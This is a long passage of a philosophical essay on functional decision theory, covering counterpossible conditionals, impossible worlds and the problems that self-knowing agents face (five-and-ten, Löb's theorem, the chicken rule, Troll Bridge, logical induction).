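Transparent Newcomb illustrates this second requirement on its own. Both boxes are transparent. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing both full. The agent sees that both are full.

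CDT and EDT recommend both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. FDT recommends one. Fiona, the FDT agent, supposes different outputs for the input "full", and in each case she counts the chance that she would have seen an empty box instead. Suppose that she would take both boxes if she saw that the second was empty:

- If the output is "one box", the predictor fills the box 99% of the time and Fiona gets $1,000,000. Otherwise she gets $1,000. The expected value is $990,010.
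- If the output is "two boxes", the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time and Fiona gets $1,001,000. Otherwise she gets $1,000. The expected value is $11,000.

(Yudkowsky and Soares print part of the second sum as "$110,00", which is a misprint for $10,010.)

These sums include situations in which the box is empty, although Fiona can see that it is full. If she took the full box as given, she would get $1,000,000 for the one-box output and $1,001,000 for the two-box output, so she should take both boxes. The expression that Yudkowsky and Soares print just before their calculation includes the observation that the box is full. Taken literally, it recommends taking both boxes, but their calculation leaves the observation out.

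An agent on the contingent reading must also choose whether to take the full box as given. Suppose Omar, who scans brains, is the predictor. If she intervenes on her type without taking the full box as given, she gets Fiona's figures and takes one box. If she takes it as given, she imagines that she is a two-boxer and that Omar made one of his rare mistakes, which is possible, and she takes both boxes. She gets the same two answers if she conditions on her type instead of intervening on it.

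So Kocurek and others who find FDT's verdict here counterintuitive can't blame the counterpossible. Someone who wants to take one box doesn't need a counterpossible either. She might want to because she would also pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, a similar problem. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* traces the apparent irrationality to predictors who make counterfactual predictions. This predictor considers what the agent would do if she saw a full box, whether or not she ever sees one.

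*CDT=EDT=UDT*, an essay on how to represent decision problems, doubts that we can separate the choice of reading from the choice of whether to take the observation as given. Under the heading "Updatelessness Doesn't Factor Out", its author describes having once treated counterfactual reasoning as separate from "updateless" reasoning, which doesn't take observations as given. This doubt is partly justified, because if we describe a problem only by how the world responds to each policy, we are already not taking the observation as given. But neither reading requires that kind of description, and in Transparent Newcomb we can combine either reading with either treatment of the observation.

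The readings can still disagree when the agent sets her observations aside. A commenter on Schwarz's post proposed an example, and Schwarz restated it more fully. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She persuades him that before paying, she had worked out what FDT would recommend in his position. It recommended giving back the $9, which amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have paid.

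On the counterpossible reading, if Fred doesn't take the $20 as given, he compares $20 − $9 = $11 with $10 and gives back the $9. The commenter asks whether Fred must hallucinate a different sum in his pocket while he considers refusing. On the contingent reading he doesn't have to, because Alice, like Viktor, worked out what a theory recommends and never examined Fred. If his own rule had been different, she would still have paid him $20, so he should keep the $9 whether or not he takes the $20 as given.

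## Whether a supposition that could not be true has any content

Under FDT, Fred should give back the $9 because Alice would have paid him only $10 if FDT had recommended keeping it. On the standard theory of such conditionals, any conditional with an impossible "if" part is true. FDT could not have recommended keeping the money, so the theory makes the claim about Alice true, but it also makes it true that she would have paid him $20, or a million, if FDT had recommended keeping it.

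### Why every counterpossible comes out true

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard theory of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, illustrate it with the claim that a train wouldn't have been late if it hadn't snowed last night. To evaluate this claim, we look at the possible worlds most like ours in which it didn't snow. If the train is on time in all of them, the claim is true.

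When the "if" part of a conditional is impossible, it holds in no possible world, so there is no world where it holds and the rest of the sentence is false. The conditional is then true, just as "Every unicorn is gentle" and "Every unicorn is fierce" are both true if there are no unicorns. Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is trivially true in this way.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends vacuism. He shows that we can reach it without saying anything about which worlds are most like ours:

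1. Whether "if A, then C" is true depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those also make C true.
2. If A is impossible, no possible world makes A true, and so none makes A and C true together, whatever C says.
3. All counterpossibles therefore have the same truth value.
4. "If A, then A" is always true, even when A is impossible.
5. So all counterpossibles are true.

This makes an expected-utility comparison unworkable. Suppose Nora's function f evaluates the acts in Newcomb's problem as EDT does and returns the one with the higher value. It calculates $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so it returns "one box" and could not have returned anything else.

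Nora now applies Kocurek's version of FDT and reads f *de re*. In his simplified formula, the weight of each state is her probability that the state would obtain if f returned the act in question. If she accepts vacuism and is certain of the arithmetic, she is certain that the opaque box would be full if f returned "two boxes". She is also certain that it would be empty. Two boxes are then worth

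1 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,002,000,

which is more than the $990,000 for one box. If she used g, which returns "two boxes", the impossible supposition would be the other one. One box would be worth $1,000,000 + $0 and two boxes only $11,000. In both cases the formula recommends the act that her function doesn't return. If her function is FDT itself, FDT has to return an act that it doesn't return.

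The figures also depend on how finely she divides the states. If she separates a full box on a rainy day from a full box on a dry day, and does the same for an empty box, there are four states. Each has a weight of 1, so two boxes are now worth $2,004,000.

### Are some counterpossibles false?

FDT therefore requires some counterpossibles to be false, and some do seem to be. Daniel Nolan's best-known example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which mathematicians have since proved impossible. The claim that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had secretly succeeded sounds plainly false, since they would never have heard about it.

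In another of Nolan's examples, someone asked for 5 + 7 answers "11". It seems false that he would have got the sum right if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson disagrees, arguing that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after another eleven steps 0 would be 1, so a person with no right answers would have one. Berto and colleagues reply that this argument relies on the usual rules for adding a smaller number, which we have little reason to keep once we suppose that addition works differently.

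*Against Vacuism* argues that some scientific counterpossibles are false and others true, that this is reason enough to depart from the standard logic, and that the same goes for mathematics.

Williamson's best evidence comes from proofs by contradiction. If p were the largest prime, then p! + 1 (one more than the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p) would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. A mathematician explaining the proof asserts both conditionals, although no number can be both prime and composite. If we evaluate them at impossible worlds where the consequences of a supposition needn't hold, we risk making good steps in a proof false. Schwarz has the same practice in mind when he warns that FDT is "doomed" if subjunctive supposition works as it does in mathematics.

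Berto and colleagues answer that context determines what we hold fixed. In a proof we hold fixed the ordinary facts about addition and division, so both conditionals are true. But in a discussion of finitism, the view that there are only finitely many numbers, we may say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime, since there we don't hold fixed that every number has a successor. Williamson objects that one could escape almost any deductive argument by appealing to context, and that it is hard to hear the argument about primes as bad in any context.

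He also explains why some counterpossibles seem false. To judge a conditional, we suppose the "if" part and reason from it until we reach either the "then" part or something that conflicts with it, in which case we reject the conditional. This works well when the supposition is possible, but an impossible supposition can lead to both a conclusion and its opposite, and we stop at whichever we reach first. For example, it seems false that 290 would be divisible by 3 if 289 were, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But we can also derive, in more steps, that 290 *would* be divisible by 3.

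This explanation is unwelcome to defenders of FDT. On this account, "If f returned 'two boxes', the opaque box would be empty" sounds right because it takes only a few steps to infer the prediction from the function's output. Inferring that the box is full requires reasoning through a contradiction, which nobody bothers to do. So Williamson can grant Yudkowsky and Soares that people find such conditionals easy to judge, and still deny that the ones people accept are any truer than the ones they reject.

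The explanation doesn't fit every case. Berto and colleagues consider what would be true if it were both raining and not raining. It seems false that it would be Tuesday, and also false that it would not be Tuesday. Williamson says we reject one such conditional because we have accepted its opposite, but here we accept neither. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) explains why Williamson distrusts such examples in general. A mental shortcut's mistakes feel as intuitive as its correct results, so a theory that fits all our intuitions may be fitting the mistakes too.

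Nora doesn't have to wait for this dispute to end. Even if vacuism is correct about the English word "if", a decision theorist could introduce a new kind of supposition for mathematical falsehoods and tell agents to use that, but she would then have to define it.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to do without a definition by using the fact that anything follows from a falsehood. If we suppose that FDT returns an act it doesn't return, we can prove that 0 = 1, but if we suppose the act it does return, we can't, provided mathematics is consistent. So we could rule out every supposition from which 0 = 1 follows, and the act that remains is the one FDT recommends. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* describes this idea as speculative and unlikely to work.

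As the post acknowledges, failing to find a proof that a supposition is consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent. Agents that search for proofs about their own code face a similar problem. A more basic difficulty is that the test would only show Nora what f returns, which she could learn by running f. It gives her no reason to think that one box is better than two. And FDT is supposed to reach its output by comparing acts, so without a way to compare them there is no output to test for.

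### Incoherent probabilities

Schwarz also worries about the agent's probabilities. Nora is certain that 990,000 is larger than 11,000, and that f returns the act with the larger figure. She then supposes that f returns "two boxes". If she remains certain of the other two facts, her certainties entail that f does *not* return "two boxes". The probability axioms require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties, so she must give probability 1 to both the supposition and its negation. She can't satisfy the axioms, because they also require those two probabilities to add up to 1.

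She could give up some of the arithmetic, but Schwarz thinks this would be worse, because if she is no longer sure whether 0 = 1, "all bets are off".

The worry also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that James Joyce's representation theorem for CDT carries over to FDT. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain basic conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility. Schwarz doubts that Joyce's theorem carries over, because it assumes that probabilities remain coherent when the agent supposes something.

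### Two envelopes on Tuesday

Schwarz's other worry is whether FDT's outputs in different problems change together. For example, on Tuesday Nora can take one or both of two envelopes that each contain $1,000, and nobody has predicted her choice. On Friday she faces Newcomb's problem. Say that f in fact returns "one envelope" on Tuesday and "one box" on Friday.

Taking one envelope looks like a mistake, and FDT should be able to explain why. So we suppose that f returned "both envelopes" instead and compare her expected winnings over the week:

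| Supposition about Tuesday | Friday's output stays the same | Friday's output becomes "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| One envelope (the actual output) | $991,000 | Not applicable |
| Both envelopes | $992,000 | $13,000 |

If Friday's output stays the same, f should have returned "both envelopes" on Tuesday. But perhaps a function that took both envelopes on Tuesday would also take both boxes on Friday. The predictor would then probably leave the opaque box empty, so Nora would do better to give up $1,000 on Tuesday. In that case, FDT would be recommending one envelope because taking one box is better in a different problem.

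We can't learn by inspecting f which other function it would resemble if it were different from itself, because f returns "one envelope" on Tuesday and nothing else.

### Impossible worlds

Nolan, Berto and others respond by adding impossible worlds to the standard theory. In one version, such a world is described by a list of the sentences true there, and the list may break any law of logic. For every sentence A, a relation links each world to those where A is true, other things being equal. "If A, then C" is true at a world when C is true in all the worlds this relation links to it. Berto and colleagues, who set out this version, also require that only possible worlds count when A is possible, so that ordinary conditionals behave as before.

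This blocks the step from a falsehood to everything else. An impossible world in which f returns "two boxes" needn't contain a round square, or have 0 = 1. But there are many such worlds. Suppose that the predictor simulates f:

| World | f returns | The simulation returns | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | One box | One box | Full |
| Impossible world 1 | Two boxes | Two boxes | Empty |
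| Impossible world 2 | Two boxes | One box | Full |

FDT requires the relevant world to be world 1, which keeps the match between the function and the simulation, rather than world 2, which keeps the physical facts about the simulation and the box. The semantics permits either choice because it leaves the relation between worlds open, and Berto and colleagues say that context determines that relation.

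That is reasonable to say about conversations, in which people share a purpose and usually know what the others take for granted. But Nora is alone with two boxes and a choice to make. She has to decide for herself whether to hold fixed the match or the contents of the box, and she hoped the theory would tell her which.

Williamson discusses an attempt by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno to measure closeness more exactly. They first count the sentences in each impossible world that conflict with the relevant background facts. If two worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the implications that a speaker could recognise without further evidence. Williamson objects that counting does not help when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences. Even if it did, context would still have to supply the background facts.

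Impossible worlds also make conditionals sensitive to wording. Berto and colleagues accept that astronomy would be badly mistaken if the Morning Star were not the Evening Star. But if the Morning Star were not the *Morning* Star, logic rather than astronomy would be badly mistaken, although both names refer to Venus. Williamson thinks that conditionals about the world should not depend on our choice of names. Berto and colleagues think that a conditional can depend on this choice even when it is not about how anyone represents the world.

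This freedom is awkward for FDT. Suppose Nora's name for her function is "f" and the name for the same function in the predictor's textbook is "h". In some impossible worlds, f returns "two boxes" and h still returns "one box". Whether the box would be empty could then depend on which name she used when she asked.

### Variables for mathematical facts

Other philosophers extend the method of causal graphs. Kocurek counts Alastair Wilson, Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley among them. Their graphs contain variables for matters that could not have been otherwise. An arrow can mean that one fact holds because of another, even when neither is an event.

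In Nora's case, an arrow could run from "990,000 is larger than 11,000" to f's output, with further arrows from f's output to her act and to the simulation. If we intervene to set the output to "two boxes", the simulation returns "two boxes" and the box is probably empty. The arithmetic stays as it is, and we never derive a contradiction from it, because the intervention replaces the rule that connected the arithmetic to the output.

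A graph can also deal with the envelopes if it has separate variables for what f returns on Tuesday and on Friday. With no arrow between the two variables, changing Tuesday's output doesn't affect Friday's.

On this approach, the pattern of dependence among mathematical facts determines which answers are correct. Nora could discover part of this pattern by reading a program for f and seeing which results it uses to compute others. But different programs can compute the same function in different orders, so the program may not reveal what the function itself depends on.

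Predictors that only approximate f are harder still. Suppose the predictor uses a simpler function, k, which rounds all figures to the nearest $10,000 before comparing them. The outputs of f and k both depend on how the values of the two acts compare, but neither function uses the other. If Nora intervenes on f's output, k still returns "one box", the opaque box probably stays full, and she should take both boxes. If she intervenes further back, on the comparison of values, both functions return "two boxes" and she should take only the opaque box. FDT tells her to intervene on f's output. Its advocates would presumably want to draw an arrow from f to k, because the predictor chose k to match f. But the predictor's reason for choosing k doesn't make k's output depend on f's.

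### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak take a third approach, on which we can suppose the impossible using only possible worlds. When somebody says, "If Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets," she is probably imagining that we used the word "planet" differently, not that Pluto was larger. Similarly, we can understand an impossible supposition as a change in what some of its words mean. To evaluate a counterpossible, we take reasonable pairs of an interpretation and a world that make the "if" part true, and check whether the rest is true on those pairs too.

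Kocurek reports that this method and impossible worlds yield the same logic for simple sentences that combine "and", "or", "not" and the counterfactual "if". The two differ only in richer languages.

If Nora interprets "f" as a name for g, which returns "two boxes", then the sentence "f returns 'two boxes'" is true even in the actual world, where the predictor has simulated her real function and the opaque box is probably full. But she can also pair this interpretation with a world in which she uses g and the predictor has simulated g. In that world, the box is probably empty.

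Clara could have considered that second world on the contingent reading. But the interpretive approach goes further because it also applies to Viktor, who works from a textbook. Clara can reinterpret "d" as a name for a two-boxing function and consider a world in which Viktor's textbook contains that function. This world is possible, but the contingent reading gave her no reason to consider it, since changing her own rule doesn't change the book.

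Once an agent has chosen a pair, she can work out what is in the box by ordinary reasoning, which is an advantage over impossible worlds. The difficult part is choosing the pair. Kocurek says that only a few interpretations are reasonable in any context, but acknowledges that the problem of counterpossibles in a sense remains. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* similarly says that the difficulty is FDT's failure to specify what depends on what, and that representing counterpossibles in a formal logic such as Kocurek's "hyperlogic" isn't hard.

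### Whose "not"?

Kocurek also uses the interpretive approach to answer the worry about incoherent probabilities. He distinguishes the logical words a theorist uses to describe an agent from the ones the agent uses in her own thinking. Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept every sentence of the form "A or not A". A theorist who uses classical logic can still describe their beliefs with ordinary probabilities, as long as she doesn't assume that they mean by "not" what she does.

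Now suppose that Nora imagines that f returns "two boxes" while also holding on to the arithmetic that shows it doesn't. A theorist could describe her imagined beliefs like this:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nora's sentence "f returns 'two boxes'" is true | 1 |
| Nora's sentence "f does not return 'two boxes'" is true | 1 |
| It is not the case that Nora's sentence "f returns 'two boxes'" is true | 0 |

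The axioms apply to the theorist's "not", which appears in the last row, so the probabilities in the first and last rows must add up to 1, and they do. The middle row contains Nora's "not", which works differently under her supposition, so that row can have probability 1 without breaking any axiom.

This shows that an impossible supposition needn't produce incoherent probabilities, but it doesn't settle what Nora's probabilities should be. She could satisfy the axioms by being 99% sure that the box would be empty or 99% sure that it would be full. Each situation she imagines must also have only one payoff. If her sentences "the box is full" and "the box is empty" were both true in the same situation, the theorist could describe her state coherently, but Nora wouldn't know how much money to count.

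Kocurek's distinction also does not save the claim about Joyce's theorem, because Schwarz has a second objection to that claim. The theorem requires that when an agent supposes an act, she supposes that she performs it. But in the blackmail cases, an agent whose function recommends refusing will probably never get the chance to refuse. This mismatch between the recommendation and the act would remain even if the probabilities were coherent.

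Some defenders of FDT point instead to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. It could help Nora until she works out what f returns. After that, like a mathematician who has seen a proof, she has ruled out the other outputs, and a probability for each sentence doesn't determine what she should suppose about them.

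### Is there any fact to find?

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, published on the blog Bentham's Bulldog in 2026, argues that these questions have no answers. The predictor in Newcomb's problem presumably doesn't run exactly the same algorithm as the agent. According to the essay, there is clearly no fact about whether the predictor's algorithm would have returned "two boxes" if the agent's had, and FDT therefore gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

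*Cheating Death in Damascus* is more optimistic. It admits that FDT is underspecified but holds that we can deal with the classic decision problems without a theory of counterpossibles. That is plausible when the problem stipulates that the prediction depends on the agent's function, but less so when it stipulates only that the predictor is reliable, as the usual statement of Newcomb's problem does.

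The essay considers an obvious solution, using correlations, but concludes that this turns FDT into a form of updateless EDT. On this approach, the agent asks what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm returned "two boxes". If the predictor looks only at a gene that is common among two-boxers, learning that her algorithm returns "one box" would make her expect a full box, so she would take one box. FDT is not supposed to recommend one-boxing in this case, just as it is not supposed to when the predictor goes by eye colour.

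The essay also has a counterexample to the proposal that the agent should count only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude a gene because it isn't an algorithm. In the example, an algorithm checks whether a person has a certain lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her algorithm's output is then correlated with another algorithm's, so she would refrain from smoking, although smoking does her no harm.

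This argument works against replacing counterpossibles with correlations, but it doesn't show that every counterpossible is indeterminate. The remark that there is "clearly" no fact about the predictor is an appeal to intuition, and someone who accepts dependence among mathematical facts will reject it. Still, the example with f and k suggests that such a person may not get the answers FDT requires.

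*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies by giving up counterpossibles. Its agent looks for processes that match her own, using tests she can carry out. In the gene case, she would have to see the gene change with her decision, and she won't, so she takes both boxes. The algorithm that checks for the lesion fails the same test, since its result wouldn't change if she decided differently.

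A footnote to the post explains how such an agent avoids drawing absurd conclusions. She considers several acts but performs only one, so her other suppositions are false. If she reasoned from them for long enough, she would reach a contradiction and could then derive anything. The usual remedy is to describe a nearby consistent world. Pragmatic FDT instead fixes in advance how the agent models her own function and what counts as a match, so that she stops reasoning before she reaches the contradiction.

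This resembles what Williamson thinks people do anyway, except that the agent deliberately chooses where to stop. We can judge such a limit by how well she does with it, and she won't always do well. Her method would fail, for example, with the predictor in the footnote, who rewards her for choosing the act she ranks second.

A defender of FDT could also concede that nothing outside the agent makes counterpossibles true. Many decision theorists already treat probabilities as an agent's own opinions, and they could treat her views about what depends on what the same way. FDT would then give definite advice to anyone with definite views. But someone who gives rain a 20% chance can check her forecasts against how often it rains, whereas nobody can observe what happens when f returns an act that it doesn't return. Two agents could agree about everything they can observe, disagree about what would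 follow if f returned "two boxes", and make different choices.

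## Agents that know their own source code

On the contingent reading, an agent supposes that she uses a different function. This is easiest for someone who doesn't know which function she uses. It is harder for a deterministic program that has read its own source code, because its code and inputs determine its output, which it may be able to work out.

Suppose a robot has to choose between two acts, X and Y. It has read its own code, A, and knows its inputs. A returns X on those inputs, so the robot can't coherently suppose that it runs A on them and does Y. It could keep A and suppose that A returns Y, which is counterpossible. Or it could suppose that it runs another program, which is possible but conflicts with the code it has read. Kocurek's condition, Counterfactual Robustness, would require the robot to keep A, but we still have no argument that it should.

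Conditioning doesn't help, because an agent can't condition on an act it is certain it won't perform. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that standard probability theory makes such certainty hard to avoid. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that is certain of its code and inputs must also be certain of its act.

A robot can't be quite certain of its hardware. A cosmic ray could flip a bit and make it do Y even if its source code says otherwise, so Y has a small probability and the robot can condition on it. But conditioning can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a robot will take $5 rather than $10 unless a cosmic ray damages it, and the damage would cost $50 to repair. Given that it takes the $10, a cosmic ray has almost certainly damaged it, so it expects to end up $40 poorer, and the $5 looks better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares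 and Fallenstein 2014) gives a similar example and concludes that conditioning would be unsatisfactory even if it were always defined, because it takes into account whatever could have caused the act, which may have nothing to do with whether the act is good.

### A graph or a search for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein tried to formalise the counterpossible in two ways, one with graphs and one with proofs. Both are versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), the forerunner of FDT.

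The graphical version works much as FDT does, except that the agent sets the node for its own algorithm to a whole policy. Somebody still has to draw the graph and deal with the difficulties Soares and Fallenstein raised about disguised and imperfect copies. An accurate model of the world contains transistors or molecules, not a node labelled "my algorithm". Replacing the transistors with one node may leave out something that matters; for example, some acts take more computation than others and could overheat the machine.

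The proof-based version has no graph. It treats the environment as an algorithm E, which computes the outcome and contains the agent's algorithm A somewhere inside it. Any copies of A are also part of E, so a proof about what E returns has to take them into account, and nobody needs to label them in advance. The method works as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and start with the best.
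2. For each policy, check whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if A returns this policy, then E returns this outcome".
3. Return the first policy for which there is such a proof.
4. If there is none, move on to the next outcome. If there are no proofs for any outcome, return a default policy.

The "if" here is the material conditional of ordinary logic, which is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false.

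Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent's possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The search starts with 0 and finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher predicts the agent by working through the same algorithm, so it returns "refuse".

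The method fails for a program that always returns "Low". Its available policies are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't return Med. It therefore proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3, since a material conditional with a false "if" part is true. If the search considers Med before High, it will identify Med as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program should count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would then count as one too.

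The search does better when the algorithm it evaluates is the search itself. Suppose it found a proof that it doesn't return Med. It would then also have a vacuous proof that Med leads to the best outcome, so it would return Med, making the first proof's conclusion false. If arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists.

The method also needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, and no computer can do this in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program. A more serious limit is that the method recognises a good policy only if it can prove what the policy leads to. This may be impossible when chance is involved, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do. If we replace the proofs with probabilities conditional on "A returns this policy", the agent may again have to condition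 on an event with probability zero.

Being a good predictor can also hurt an agent of this kind. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human doesn't know how UDT works, but he has heard that it predicts people very well, so he writes 9. The agent has simulated him, so its best choice is to write 1.

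### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that seems well suited to this choice:

- Spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
- If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
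- Otherwise, take the $10.

The program has access to its own source code and that of its very simple world, which pays out whichever amount the program takes. If the program searches for proofs for long enough, it always takes the $5, although we would expect it to find no proof that the $5 is better and so to take the $10.

Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

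1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The agent will eventually find it and take the $5, since 5 is greater than 0.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is vacuously true.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

This shows that a proof of S would make S true, but not that such a proof exists. To show that one exists, we need a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In plain words, if a system of logic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can prove S.

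The theorem is surprising, because we might expect a good system of arithmetic to prove, for every sentence S, that if there is a proof of S, then S is true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how the theorem generalises Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let S be a contradiction. A system that could prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" would in effect have proved its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove S. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

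The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence G that refers to itself: "If G has a proof, then S." Logicians can construct such sentences with much the same technique that lets a program print its own code. Assume that the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S". The argument, which the system can carry out itself, is as follows:

1. Suppose that G has a proof.
2. The system can check this proof, so it can also prove that G has a proof.
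3. G is the sentence "if G has a proof, then S", so the system can combine the two and prove S.
4. By the assumption, S is true.
5. So if G has a proof, then S. But this is G itself, so the system has now proved G.
6. G therefore has a proof, and S follows.

The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows its own code, so its logic can prove that if S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem, its logic can then prove S itself. The agent finds this proof, which Demski and Garrabrant call a "spurious proof", and takes the $5. More thinking wouldn't correct the mistake, because the agent hasn't proved anything false. It doesn't take the $10, so every material conditional that begins "if the agent takes the $10" is true.

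A real program can search only for proofs up to a certain length, and the original theorem doesn't deal with length. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a version that does, under some assumptions about the proof system's efficiency. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces one of these assumptions, about how long a system takes to check its own proofs, with a weaker claim that has been proved. According to Levine, it is still an open problem how much longer the proof that the theorem guarantees may have to be.

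Löb's theorem can also help agents. The program FairBot cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots play each other, if there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so they do cooperate, even if their programs aren't identical. Neither FairBot has to evaluate what would follow if it defected. The five-and-ten problem arises because the agent uses a proof about an act it won't perform to decide whether to perform it.

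A different search procedure may not solve this. The agent could look for any proof about the results of its acts, trying short proofs first. It would then take the $10 in the simple version, because the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is very easy to find. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to analyse. If the world's code is complicated enough, the shortest proof may be spurious, even if the agent would still receive whatever it takes.

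Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns what each act leads to. This can work if the agent faces similar choices many times and can't predict when it is about to act at random. But doing something at random can have different results from doing it as a rule. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee a random theft, or might forgive it as a one-off, so the agent could learn that stealing pays. If its rule recommended stealing, though, the interviewer would see this in the code. The agent therefore can't learn from random acts what it needs to know for the policy supposition.

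### Acting against the proof

Some researchers add a "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't perform an act performs that act at once. The rule prevents the agent from proving what it will do before it has compared its options. If the agent's logic is consistent and proves only truths about its acts, the agent never has to apply the rule.

The chicken rule blocks the argument in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose again that S has a proof. S implies that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and the agent can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so it can prove that it doesn't take the $10. Under the chicken rule it then takes the $10, which makes S false. So a proof of S no longer makes S true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

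However, the rule itself can give rise to another argument of the same kind. Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge*, where he credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a stupid reason. In the version with probabilities, the agent is certain of whatever its logic proves, and it decides as follows:

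- If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses.
- If it gives not crossing a probability of zero, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise, it does whatever has the higher expected utility, and wades if there is a tie.

The stupid reason is the one in the first line. Let T be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose that T has a proof. The agent is then certain of T, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading.
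2. Suppose that it crosses all the same. It can't have done so because crossing looked better, so it must have given crossing a probability of zero.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if T has a proof, T is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, T has a proof.

The agent is now certain that the bridge would explode, so it wades. It would do the same even if the explosion were worth only −0.000001. Although the agent can't be sure that its logic is consistent, we would expect it to weigh a small chance of disaster against a large chance of getting 10, rather than treat disaster as certain.

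In a version without probabilities, the agent acts only on what it can prove, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. Demski thinks it is reasonable for this agent to wade, because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. But he objects to the agent's reason for wading, which is that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He compares this to refusing to smoke in Smoking Lesion, where the agent also treats an act as bad because it would be a symptom of something bad.

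One commenter thought the reasoning was sane because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Demski replied with an analogy to chess. A player considering a move shouldn't think, "I would have to be insane to play that, so I would probably play the rest of the game badly too." She has to work out what the move leads to before she can tell whether it is insane. Otherwise she might avoid a good move only because she has always avoided it.

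This criticism of the agent seems right, and it fits what people do when they suppose that they act differently. But it doesn't tell us how to build an agent that reasons this way. The agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs without the chicken rule and to Troll Bridge with it. Demski says that a full account of counterpossibles might offer another solution, or that we may have to accept that agents who reason logically will be vulnerable to some problems of this kind.

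### Logical induction

So far, the agents with probabilities have been certain of everything that follows from what they know. Logical induction, which some defenders of FDT hope to use, drops this assumption. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate why this is needed with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, the usual axioms of probability require us to be as sure of this as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. But a sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would say it has about a 10% chance of being a 7.

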